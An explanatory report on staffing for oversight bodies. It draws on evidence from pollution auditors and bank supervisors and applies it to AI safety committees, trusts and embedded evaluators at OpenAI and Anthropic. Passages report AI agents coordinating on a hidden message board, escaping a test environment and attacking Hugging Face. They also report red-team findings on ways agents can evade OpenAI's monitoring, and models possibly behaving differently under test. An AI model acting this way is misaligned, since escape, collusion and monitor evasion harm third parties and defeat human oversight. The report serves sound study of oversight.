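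On paper, the system already covered every eligible plant and had safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants, a firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. Yet plants and auditors both told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements. Independent engineers repeated some of the readings at the same spots, usually within a couple of weeks, and found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed the plant within the legal limit. The false readings tended to sit just below the limit, where they looked plausible.

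The trial covered 473 plants. For half of them, the researchers changed four things:

1. The plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

False passes fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent of readings. Plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants cut the most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

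Neither more audits nor better auditors explain the improvement. The reform did not change the number of required visits. Some firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time, and they already knew how to measure pollution, but they reported more truthfully about the plants they had been assigned to.

Higher pay is harder to rule out as an explanation. The new fee was well above the market price, so part of the change may have happened because auditors could at last afford to take the readings. They also had more to lose if the regulator struck them off. Because all four changes were introduced together, Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each contributed, although they found some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

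The trial therefore shows that independence backed by adequate pay and rechecks can improve oversight without additional visits, but not that independence alone would have done so. The comparison with the inspection trial is also loose, since private auditors and state inspectors do different jobs. But the plants had previously chosen and paid their own auditors, much as Boeing employs the people who certify its aircraft.

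### Surprise inspections of Italian banks

Inspections chosen almost at random have worked better in Italian banks than in Gujarat's factories. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020) covers small mutual banks, which lend mainly to local businesses, from 2010 to 2017.

The Bank of Italy, the country's central bank, chose which banks to inspect in two steps rather than by lottery. Each year it first screened the banks and excluded the roughly half that passed. A confidential algorithm then ranked the rest, and supervisors told the researchers that this ranking depended more on factors such as location and organization than on a bank's health. Inspectors worked down the list as far as staffing in each region allowed. In an average year, 143 banks were eligible and inspectors visited 77.

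The staff shortage thus created the comparison group. The difference between visited and unvisited banks roughly indicates what another team of inspectors would achieve. The estimate holds only if the algorithm was as neutral as the supervisors described. The researchers couldn't see its formula, but they checked that the two groups had similar finances and followed similar trends beforehand.

Inspections were unannounced and involved an average of five people. Three came from the central office in Rome, which reduced the risk that they would favour a local bank, and two came from the local office and knew the area's businesses. The inspectors could read loan applications, internal documents and emails that banks do not include in their regular reports to the supervisor.

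In the quarter after a visit, inspected banks increased the loans they classed as bad by about 3.6 percent. They had evidently been hiding losses, which a bank can do by lending a failing business more money so that it keeps up payments on its old loan. Total lending fell by 2.3 percent and took seven quarters to recover, but the banks cut lending only to failing businesses. Healthier businesses received more credit, invested more and hired more people.

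Inspected banks also became more likely to lose board members, and they hired more staff for their own control departments. A time-limited outside inspection therefore changed who watched the bank for the rest of the year.

Three differences from Gujarat probably explain much of the contrast. The Bank of Italy screened out the healthier banks before choosing almost at random among the rest, so the extra visits went to banks with a fair chance of problems. Inspectors saw documents that the supervisor otherwise lacked. They could also make a bank reclassify a loan on the spot, and the central bank could impose fines or remove administrators in serious cases. No study has varied these features one at a time, so the importance of each is unknown.

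### Foreseeing bank failures and acting on them

Better examination helps only if supervisors use what they learn. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used data on about 11,000 banks to test how well US supervisors' ratings predicted which banks would fail. They scored each measure by the chance that it ranks a bank that later failed as riskier than one that did not, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

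| Information used | Failure within the next year | Failure four to five years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' rating | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Growth in the bank's lending | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Lending growth, income, capital and funding | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| All of these | 0.96 | 0.79 |

Supervisors were excellent at recognizing banks that were about to fail, and their ratings predicted failure slightly better than the accounts alone. Four years before a failure, when there was still time to change the bank's course, its loan growth was a better warning than its rating. Correia and colleagues call the ratings reactive. More examiners would not necessarily correct this, since supervisors already receive the accounts. Supervisors would have to treat rapid growth as a reason to worry while the bank still looked profitable.

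Supervisors examined troubled banks more often and made them correct their accounts. Most failing banks faced some kind of enforcement action, but the most drastic measures were rare.

Many state-chartered banks alternate between state examiners and federal ones, who are stricter. Correia and colleagues used this rotation to test whether tougher action helps. The schedule determined which type of examiner a bank would meet as the 2008 financial crisis began. At the end of 2007, banks expecting a state examiner had nearly identical finances to those expecting a federal one.

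Strict supervision early in the crisis raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.4 percent. Failures came about 430 days sooner, and the deposit insurance fund lost roughly 9 cents less per dollar of a failed bank's assets, against an average loss of 22 cents. The saving is less certain than the other results because it is based on only 116 failures, and part of it may reflect strict examiners closing banks that were in better shape. The findings are consistent with the Dallas thrifts, where closing late also made failures more expensive.

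Strict supervision also reduced loan growth by nearly 6 percentage points over the following five years and led banks to close more branches. Correia and colleagues do not claim to know whether the savings were worth the lost credit.

Correia and colleagues compared stricter examiners with more lenient ones, so their results do not show what hiring more examiners would achieve. But resources may affect strictness. Agarwal and co-authors, who used the same rotation in 2014, linked the gap in strictness between state and federal examiners to the different weight each group gave local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in the regulators' resources.

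### Silicon Valley Bank

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a California bank for technology start-ups, looks at first like a case of too few supervisors. Its parent company's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that a bank that triples in size needs about twice the supervisory hours. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, had 3 percent fewer supervisory staff in 2022 than in 2016, although the banking industry's assets had grown by 37 percent. On March 9, 2023, customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

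But the supervisors had found many of the bank's problems. In late 2021 they issued six findings about its liquidity, meaning its ability to repay customers who want their money back. In 2022 they rated its governance and controls deficient. When it failed it had 31 unresolved findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. In 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners noticed weaknesses in how it managed this risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. Supervisors also planned to downgrade the bank but had not finalized the downgrade when it collapsed.

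The official reviews gave different weight to staff, speed and willingness to act:

- The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, blamed the bank's managers and directors first. It concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough. It reported the fall in staff, but put more emphasis on a policy of lighter supervision, under which examiners felt they needed more evidence before they could act.
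- GAO concluded that regulators had identified the risks but did not escalate their actions in time.
- California's banking regulator, which shared responsibility for the bank, also criticized the slow response. It promised to review its staffing for the largest banks.
- The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth and complexity, which is partly a matter of having the right examiners in place.

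The staffing explanation fits 2019 to 2021 better than it fits the bank's last year. A larger team with experience of large banks might have examined the bank more closely while it was tripling in size. The Federal Reserve moved it to the group that supervises larger institutions in early 2021, but the first full rating under that group's standards came in August 2022, when rising interest rates were already reducing the value of its bonds. After that, more examiners might only have added to the bank's 31 existing findings, which it was already slow to resolve.

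Signature Bank in New York, which failed two days later, better supports the staffing explanation. In its review, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation admitted that it had been unable to staff a dedicated examination team adequately since 2017, and that this had affected the timeliness and quality of its work. But it also faulted supervisors for not escalating their concerns sooner.

### When one more overseer pays

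The number of problems that an extra overseer gets fixed depends on a chain of quantities:

problems fixed = visits × share of visits where a serious, undiscovered problem exists × chance that the overseer spots and reports it × chance that the organization then fixes it

Because the terms multiply, one very small term keeps the result small even when the others are large. In the invented example below, a new inspector makes 40 visits a year, and each row after the first changes one term.

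| Situation | Undiscovered problem present | Spotted and reported | Fixed | Problems fixed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 75% | 2.4 |
| Other inspectors have already covered the ground | 2% | 80% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Good information about where to look | 30% | 80% | 75% | 7.2 |
| The inspected organization picks and pays the inspector | 10% | 20% | 75% | 0.6 |
| The oversight body cannot enforce its findings | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.3 |

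In the last row, a second inspector would raise the number of problems fixed from 0.3 to 0.6 a year, while giving the first inspector real power to enforce findings would raise it to 2.4. An extra overseer therefore helps most where much of the activity is unexamined, the body knows roughly where to look, the overseer gains nothing by staying quiet, and somebody can compel a correction. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) likewise recommends that bank supervisors improve their staffing and enforcement powers together.

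The calculation leaves out deterrence, which produced the whole gain in Java. This omission matters most for bodies that inspect almost none of the organizations they oversee, because organizations that never expect an inspection have little to fear. It matters less in a place like Gujarat, where the dirtiest plants already expected up to ten visits a year.

The gains may also fade. Olken warns that auditors who return to the same villages year after year may build relationships that make bribery easier, and suggests rotating them. The Gujarat auditors' old three-year limit was a similar rule, but it did not prevent false readings while the plants still chose and paid them.

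An oversight body can estimate several of these quantities cheaply before it asks for more staff. If it makes a small share of its visits to randomly chosen places, it learns how many problems its usual targeting misses. Having a different team repeat a sample of checks gives an idea of how often staff overlook or suppress a fault. The age of unresolved findings is perhaps the easiest figure to collect. If most of these findings are years old, the body probably needs stronger powers, or more willingness to use those it has, before it needs more inspectors.

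## Who oversees AI companies, and with what staff and access

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model, a power most inspectors lack over the organizations they visit. As far as outsiders can tell, the committee has no staff of its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides oversight between a trust that elects most of the company's directors and a two-member board committee. In autumn 2026, both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them.

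### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) names the four members of the company's Safety and Security Committee when it became independent in September 2024: Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, which makes five members if nobody has left. He and Kolter are the only AI researchers among them. Christiano wrote on joining that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low, and he put that risk at 4 percent over the next year.

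In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business and owns 26 percent of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change in return for a list of commitments, which appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Several of them concern the committee:

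- It belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- A contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.
- Its chair may not be a director of the business but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the safety information its directors get.
- When directors of the business decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the interests of shareholders.

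On paper, this settles whether the committee can halt a release or only request a delay. The scope of the power is less clear because OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as safety and security. The committee also doesn't normally make release decisions. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model's risks, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

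Testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Kolter answered the question he had declined to answer in 2025. He said the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more data had also delayed other models. According to Not For Private Gain, he said nobody had pushed back. His testimony is the best public evidence that the committee has real authority, but he chairs the committee, and outsiders don't know which models he meant or what the committee was worried about.

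### A right to resources, but no known staff

Neither agreement gives the committee a set number of staff or a budget, and OpenAI has published neither figure. In November 2025 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy group Encode and one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, said he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire staff (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone working on oversight of the business, although the nonprofit had hired people to make grants.

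The nonprofit has a strong legal claim to resources. Under the California agreement, the business must give it the staff and services it reasonably needs for free, and if they disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. That is at least as generous as the rule requiring listed companies to pay for their audit committees' advisers. Money should not be an obstacle either, since the nonprofit's shares are worth close to $200 billion and 0.01 percent of that would be $20 million, although shares are harder to spend than cash.

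Nearly the same people sit on both boards. If the committee asked for twenty investigators and the business objected, the dispute would go to a board whose members mostly also direct the business. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two directors, including the committee's chair, sit only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano became the second a few weeks before the deadline, and he attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Employees borrowed from the company would also have divided loyalties, since they would return to it after checking it, much like the Boeing engineers who work on the FAA's behalf.

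OpenAI has not published how much time the members spend. If all five worked 242 hours a year, the average that US public-company directors reported to Spencer Stuart, their total would be 1,210 hours, or about 60 percent of one full-time job. Those hours would have to cover all their board work, including any for the business's board.

### What the committee could have known in July

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline from what OpenAI and its employees have published:

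1. From May 12, AI agents working on separate tasks exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand the significance.
2. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking skills, but advised that stopping the test "was not required".
3. On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.
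4. The agents found another way onto the internet, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face that lasted a weekend. OpenAI realized that its models were responsible about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Employees made each of these decisions within days, and the models were still in testing, so there was no release for the committee to halt. The committee's remit includes how OpenAI develops models, but to use that authority it needed someone to report the message board and explain why it mattered. Similarly, nobody told the FAA's certification engineers that Boeing had made MCAS more powerful. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone informed the committee before July 21. The company has since said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

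Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, argues that the attack was foreseeable. A committee with staff might still have missed the warning signs, as OpenAI's own specialists did, but staff who read incident reports every week would have had several chances to ask about them.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said that five trustees with no financial stake in the company would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. The company did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions. They choose the directors, who supervise the managers, so the Trust has only indirect influence over the release of any particular model.

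Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the arrangement as Anthropic's outside counsel, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees have a legal right to request any information or resources from the company that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company may refuse for reasons such as protecting confidential customer information or avoiding expense or effort that clearly outweighs the benefit to the Trust. Even exceptions that sound this narrow could limit the trustees' access, since the Justice Department also had a plausible legal reason when it made its inspector general ask permission to see certain records. Neither Anthropic's 2023 announcement nor the lawyers' account mentions a staff or a regular budget for the Trust.

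Accounts of the Trust's powers differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic had not disclosed. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, examines the company's charter as it stood before the stock market listing. The charter required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The writer presumes that the Trust would then have to act through the directors it had chosen.

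That makes a vacant board seat a problem. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston notes that directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026. They lost it about a month later, when one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three who were not, and the charter let the chief executive break ties. The seat was still empty in late October. A trust with a staff might have found a replacement sooner, although the Trust may have had good reasons to wait.

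Few of the current trustees come from AI. In *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarizes TechCrunch's reporting and lists four trustees as of October 2026: Neil Shah, a global health expert who chairs the Trust; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Christiano, an AI alignment specialist, was one of the five founding trustees in 2023 and now sits on the committee of Anthropic's competitor. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the Trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

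### What the October prospectus added

A company that sells shares to the public must first publish a prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, confirms that the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also states that the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19.

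According to 凤凰网, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the nominee for one of the Trust's four seats and put the decision to a vote of employees. Losing that seat would leave the Trust with three of the seven seats, short of a majority. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

According to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because the Trust elects most of its board, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The Trust's power over the board therefore allows a senior manager to help decide whether to contest one of the Trust's choices.

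Shareholders may also be able to remove the Trust. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. If that rule still applies and the founders' special votes count towards the total, other shareholders could not reach a supermajority without the founders.

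The board's safety and risk committee is closer to an audit committee than the Trust is. In October its two members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Microsoft finance chief. Stokel-Walker quotes the law scholar Kevin Frazier, who had not seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. Anthropic's board may have the final say in practice, but an investor could not be sure of that from the prospectus.

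### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other large developers have fewer comparable oversight bodies. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), Google DeepMind described a Responsibility and Safety Council and an AGI Safety Council, both led by its own executives. These councils may have plenty of staff and expertise, but they are part of management. Meta's Oversight Board is independent, but it reviews decisions about Facebook and Instagram posts, not the release of AI models. By the end of 2025, neither Meta nor xAI, which has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026, had announced anything like OpenAI's committee. At all three developers, the board of a much larger company is ultimately responsible for overseeing AI along with many other businesses.

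### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In October 2026 Anthropic gave this kind of access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, and compared them to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. The comparison is only partly right, since a bank examiner can order a bank to fix a problem, while METR can only publish its findings and try to persuade.

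OpenAI followed in November with four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how the parties agree on the scope of the work and settle disputes, and how assessors may talk to employees. The groups publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI has not announced how many people will take part.

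The protocols also include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which matter in a field this small. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK government's AI institute between two periods at OpenAI. As in banking, such moves spread expertise, but they can also make evaluators reluctant to criticize a future employer.

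A few people with good access can find serious gaps in a company's safeguards. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to escape notice. It also reports that no monitoring covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI has since begun monitoring all such training for its most capable models.

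METR's November assessment of Anthropic was more ambitious. METR used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of speed-up. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the speed-up. A committee that hears only from managers would have had trouble challenging the report because it would have had no other source of data.

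*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also shows the limits of METR's position. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, arguing that it could help competitors speed up. That may well be true, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central point. Five days later, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall pace, not on what it had observed in current models, so METR's estimate may have had little to do with the decision.

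### Government institutes

Governments have larger teams, but each has many companies to watch. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's website listed £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission reported more than 125 staff at its AI Office that year, though many of them did not work on the most advanced models. In 2024 Congress provided $10 million for the institute that is now the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Current figures could be quite different.

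The British and American institutes test models by agreement with the developers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand information from developers, evaluate their models and impose fines.

### Comparing people, money and access

The table uses figures from September to November 2026 unless a cell gives another date. Anthropic had about 3,000 staff in May 2026, up from roughly 300 in December 2023, according to The Information's organization chart of the company (2026). OpenAI's agreement with California mentions only "thousands of jobs".

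Company costs here are third-quarter 2026 revenue minus adjusted operating profit, which leaves out some expenses. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted margin as 11 percent, which implies costs of about $15 billion. OpenAI had $10 billion in revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so its costs were about $21 billion.

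| Oversight body | People | Time | Its own staff and money | Access | Company's staff and quarterly costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | 5, if nobody has left | Part-time, hours unknown | Unknown; the nonprofit can call on company staff | Briefings from managers; chair attends board meetings | Thousands (2025); $21 billion |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | 4, with one seat vacant | Unknown | Unknown; can request resources | Can request information, with exceptions | 3,000 (May); $15 billion |
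| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | 2 | Part-time, hours unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 3,000 (May); $15 billion |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 | Unknown | Unknown | Close to an employee's | 3,000 (May); $15 billion |
| Four evaluators at OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | On site, within an agreed scope | Thousands (2025); $21 billion |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff (2025) | Full-time | £66 million a year (2025) | By agreement | Many companies |
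| EU AI Office | Over 125 (2025) | Full-time | Unknown | Legal powers | Many companies |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Unknown | Full-time | $10 million (2024) | By agreement | Many companies |

Few of these rows can be compared directly. Six evaluators for Anthropic's 3,000 employees is one for every 500, while the FAA had one person for every 36 Boeing employees authorized to certify the company's work. The first ratio counts all of Anthropic's employees, most of whom have nothing to do with deciding whether a model is safe, while the second counts only the Boeing employees who did the checking.

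Headcount is also a flawed measure of AI companies because much of the activity that needs oversight no longer comes from people. Roughly 1,200 agents were exchanging messages at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. A company could double its agents in a month without hiring anyone, and its ratio of overseers to employees would not change.

A company's spending is no better a basis for comparison, because much of it buys computing power. A training run that costs twice as much doesn't need twice as many reviewers, just as a bank with twice the assets doesn't need twice as many examiners. The government institutes' budgets also cover many developers, so comparing one institute's budget with a single company's costs would make oversight of that company look closer than it is.

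The fairest comparison for the two companies' board safety committees is an ordinary audit committee, which also consists of part-time directors with a right to outside help. But an audit committee has internal auditors who work all year and an outside auditor whom it hires and can dismiss. Neither safety committee is known to have comparable staff. OpenAI does not publish how many evaluators work there or how long they spend on site, so they cannot be fairly compared with METR's six people at Anthropic.

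### The preparedness team

A committee without staff relies on the company's own safety specialists. According to OpenAI's 2024 announcement, the committee regularly meets representatives of the safety and security teams, as well as hearing from managers. Changes to those teams can therefore affect what the committee learns.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe and designed protections. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), which relays the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and nobody appeared to have lost a job. The company called the change streamlining before its stock market listing.

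OpenAI disputed the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. The two accounts largely agree on who does the work and differ mostly over whether those people are still a team.

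The name matters less to the committee than whether someone still combines the specialists' findings. If three specialists each judge a model acceptable in their own field, someone has to notice risks that span fields, such as better hacking skills making it easier to steal a model with dangerous knowledge of biology. Jain could do this as head of safety. If she didn't, the committee's five part-time members would have to combine the reports themselves.

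### Three dismissed researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the committee and two other bodies at the company. The three describe their former jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Jasmine Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment and was also involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

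The letter does not set out OpenAI's reasons in full, but its denials indicate what was in dispute:

- All three deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor.
- Korbak and Balesni write that their contacts with outside organizations were part of their jobs, and that internal policy was still developing during the investigation.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She writes that she asked the IT department to remove her access when she no longer needed it, that it failed to do so, and that she reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
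- The three had heard rumours about the sharing of a memo meant for the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Readers of the letter can't judge whether the dismissals were fair. An employer may have good grounds to dismiss people who share confidential material, and only the company has the records that could show what they shared. It is easier to assess the letter's wider claim that sudden dismissals under unclear rules will make remaining staff afraid to raise concerns or talk to outside evaluators. That could happen even if OpenAI was right on every disputed fact, because staff who don't know what the rules forbid will tend to avoid anything that might be forbidden.

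Fear of speaking up can greatly reduce what a committee hears. Suppose ten employees know about a serious problem, and each has a 10 percent chance of telling the committee, independently of the others. The chance that the committee hears from at least one of them is

1 − 0.9^10 = 65 percent.

If fear lowers each person's chance of speaking up to 2 percent, the committee's chance of hearing about a problem falls to 18 percent. Employees watch one another, so they may all go quiet at once if they are afraid, which would make the committee's chance lower than this calculation suggests. The committee also could not tell their silence from a lack of problems.

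Without its own staff, the committee has real authority only when managers choose to tell it about a problem or an employee takes the risk of doing so. Staff could read incident logs, attend the tests and ask why a test had resumed after a crash. Contact with the board can otherwise be informal. According to the letter, Balesni discussed his proposals for keeping models monitorable directly with board members and senior executives.

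The listing rules partly address this problem for audit committees by requiring an anonymous complaints channel. OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware don't require one for its committee. However, California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. An anonymous report about a technical problem is useful only if someone who receives it has the time and expertise to follow it up.

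The three researchers asked OpenAI to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, avoid developments that would make its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations. OpenAI announced its four embedded assessors the following month. The published protocols include rules on contact between assessors and employees.

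## How much staff an AI safety committee needs

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December they set dates for carrying it out. Each company was to hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by the end of that month. By 31 January 2027 each aims to have an independent board committee meet to review the company's compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the dated commitments Stan lists concerns staff for the committee.

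Many AI companies will have little existing oversight to build on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 companies and found that only three provided for oversight by a board-level risk committee.

### Which findings carry over to AI companies

AI safety committees are too new for anyone to have measured what staff would add, so the evidence has to come from other fields. The effect sizes found there don't transfer well to AI. Eisenbach and colleagues could estimate the value of an hour of a bank supervisor's time because they had hundreds of banks to compare. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, too few to split into two comparable groups, so researchers won't be able to estimate how many incidents an additional committee staff member prevents.

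Bank researchers could also count failures, or at least bad loans. An AI company's worst failure might happen only once, or might go unnoticed, as when a thief copies a model. Incidents and near misses are more common, but a company with good monitoring will record more of them than a careless one.

There is also little agreement on how to test AI models. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat an auditor's reading at the same chimney and expect a similar number. Two teams that test a model's hacking ability can get very different results because one team is better at drawing the ability out. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that developers may also skip tests for some capabilities, and that future models might behave differently when they detect a test. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that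 the systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. A committee therefore can't rely on repeating a test to catch a misleading result, and its staff must understand how the company ran the test.

Confidentiality is a smaller difference. Bank ratings and SEC investigations are secret too, but researchers eventually obtained data on both. AI companies' evidence may stay secret for longer because it could help competitors, which would make it hard for outsiders to judge whether a committee is doing its job.

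The explanations behind the findings apply to AI safety committees better than the numbers do, because the explanations don't depend on the industry. Directors who learn only what managers tell them will approve most of what managers propose, whether the proposal is a factory or an AI model. Auditors who depend on the audited company for work have a reason to report good news, and overloaded offices drop cases that take a lot of time.

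Keeping staff in step with growth may be even harder for an AI safety committee than it was for the Federal Reserve, whose supervisory staff took years to catch up after 2008. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used to train models was growing four to five times a year, and that major models came out about every 110 days. At that rate, if a committee took a year to get a post approved and filled, the company would release about three more models.

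### Estimating the hours

A committee can estimate how many staff it needs in four steps:

1. List the decisions and events that it should review in a year.
2. Estimate the hours of skilled work that each one takes.
3. Subtract the hours that the members can work themselves.
4. Divide the rest by the hours that one staff member works in a year.

As a formula, this is

staff needed = (hours of review − members' hours) ÷ hours per staff member

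All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Work in a year | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model releases | 12 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Risk reports | 4 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Incidents | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Standing review, such as reading logs and following up old findings | | | 1,000 |
| All work | | | 5,400 |
| Five members' own time | 5 | 300 | −1,500 |
| Left for staff | | | 3,900 |

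If each staff member works 1,600 hours a year, the committee needs 3,900 ÷ 1,600 = 2.4 staff. Without staff, its members could do only 28 percent of the work.

Now suppose that releases and incidents double. The work rises by 59 percent to 8,600 hours, of which 7,100 are left for staff, so the committee needs 4.4 people. The need for staff rises faster than the work, by 82 percent, because the members have no more time to give. A committee with enough staff at the start of a year could be far short by the end of it.

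The assumed 300 hours of review work a year per member is probably too high, since US public-company directors reported an average of 242 hours a year for all their board work. If the five members each spent only 150 hours on reviews, the committee would need 2.9 staff instead of 2.4.

### Checking the hours

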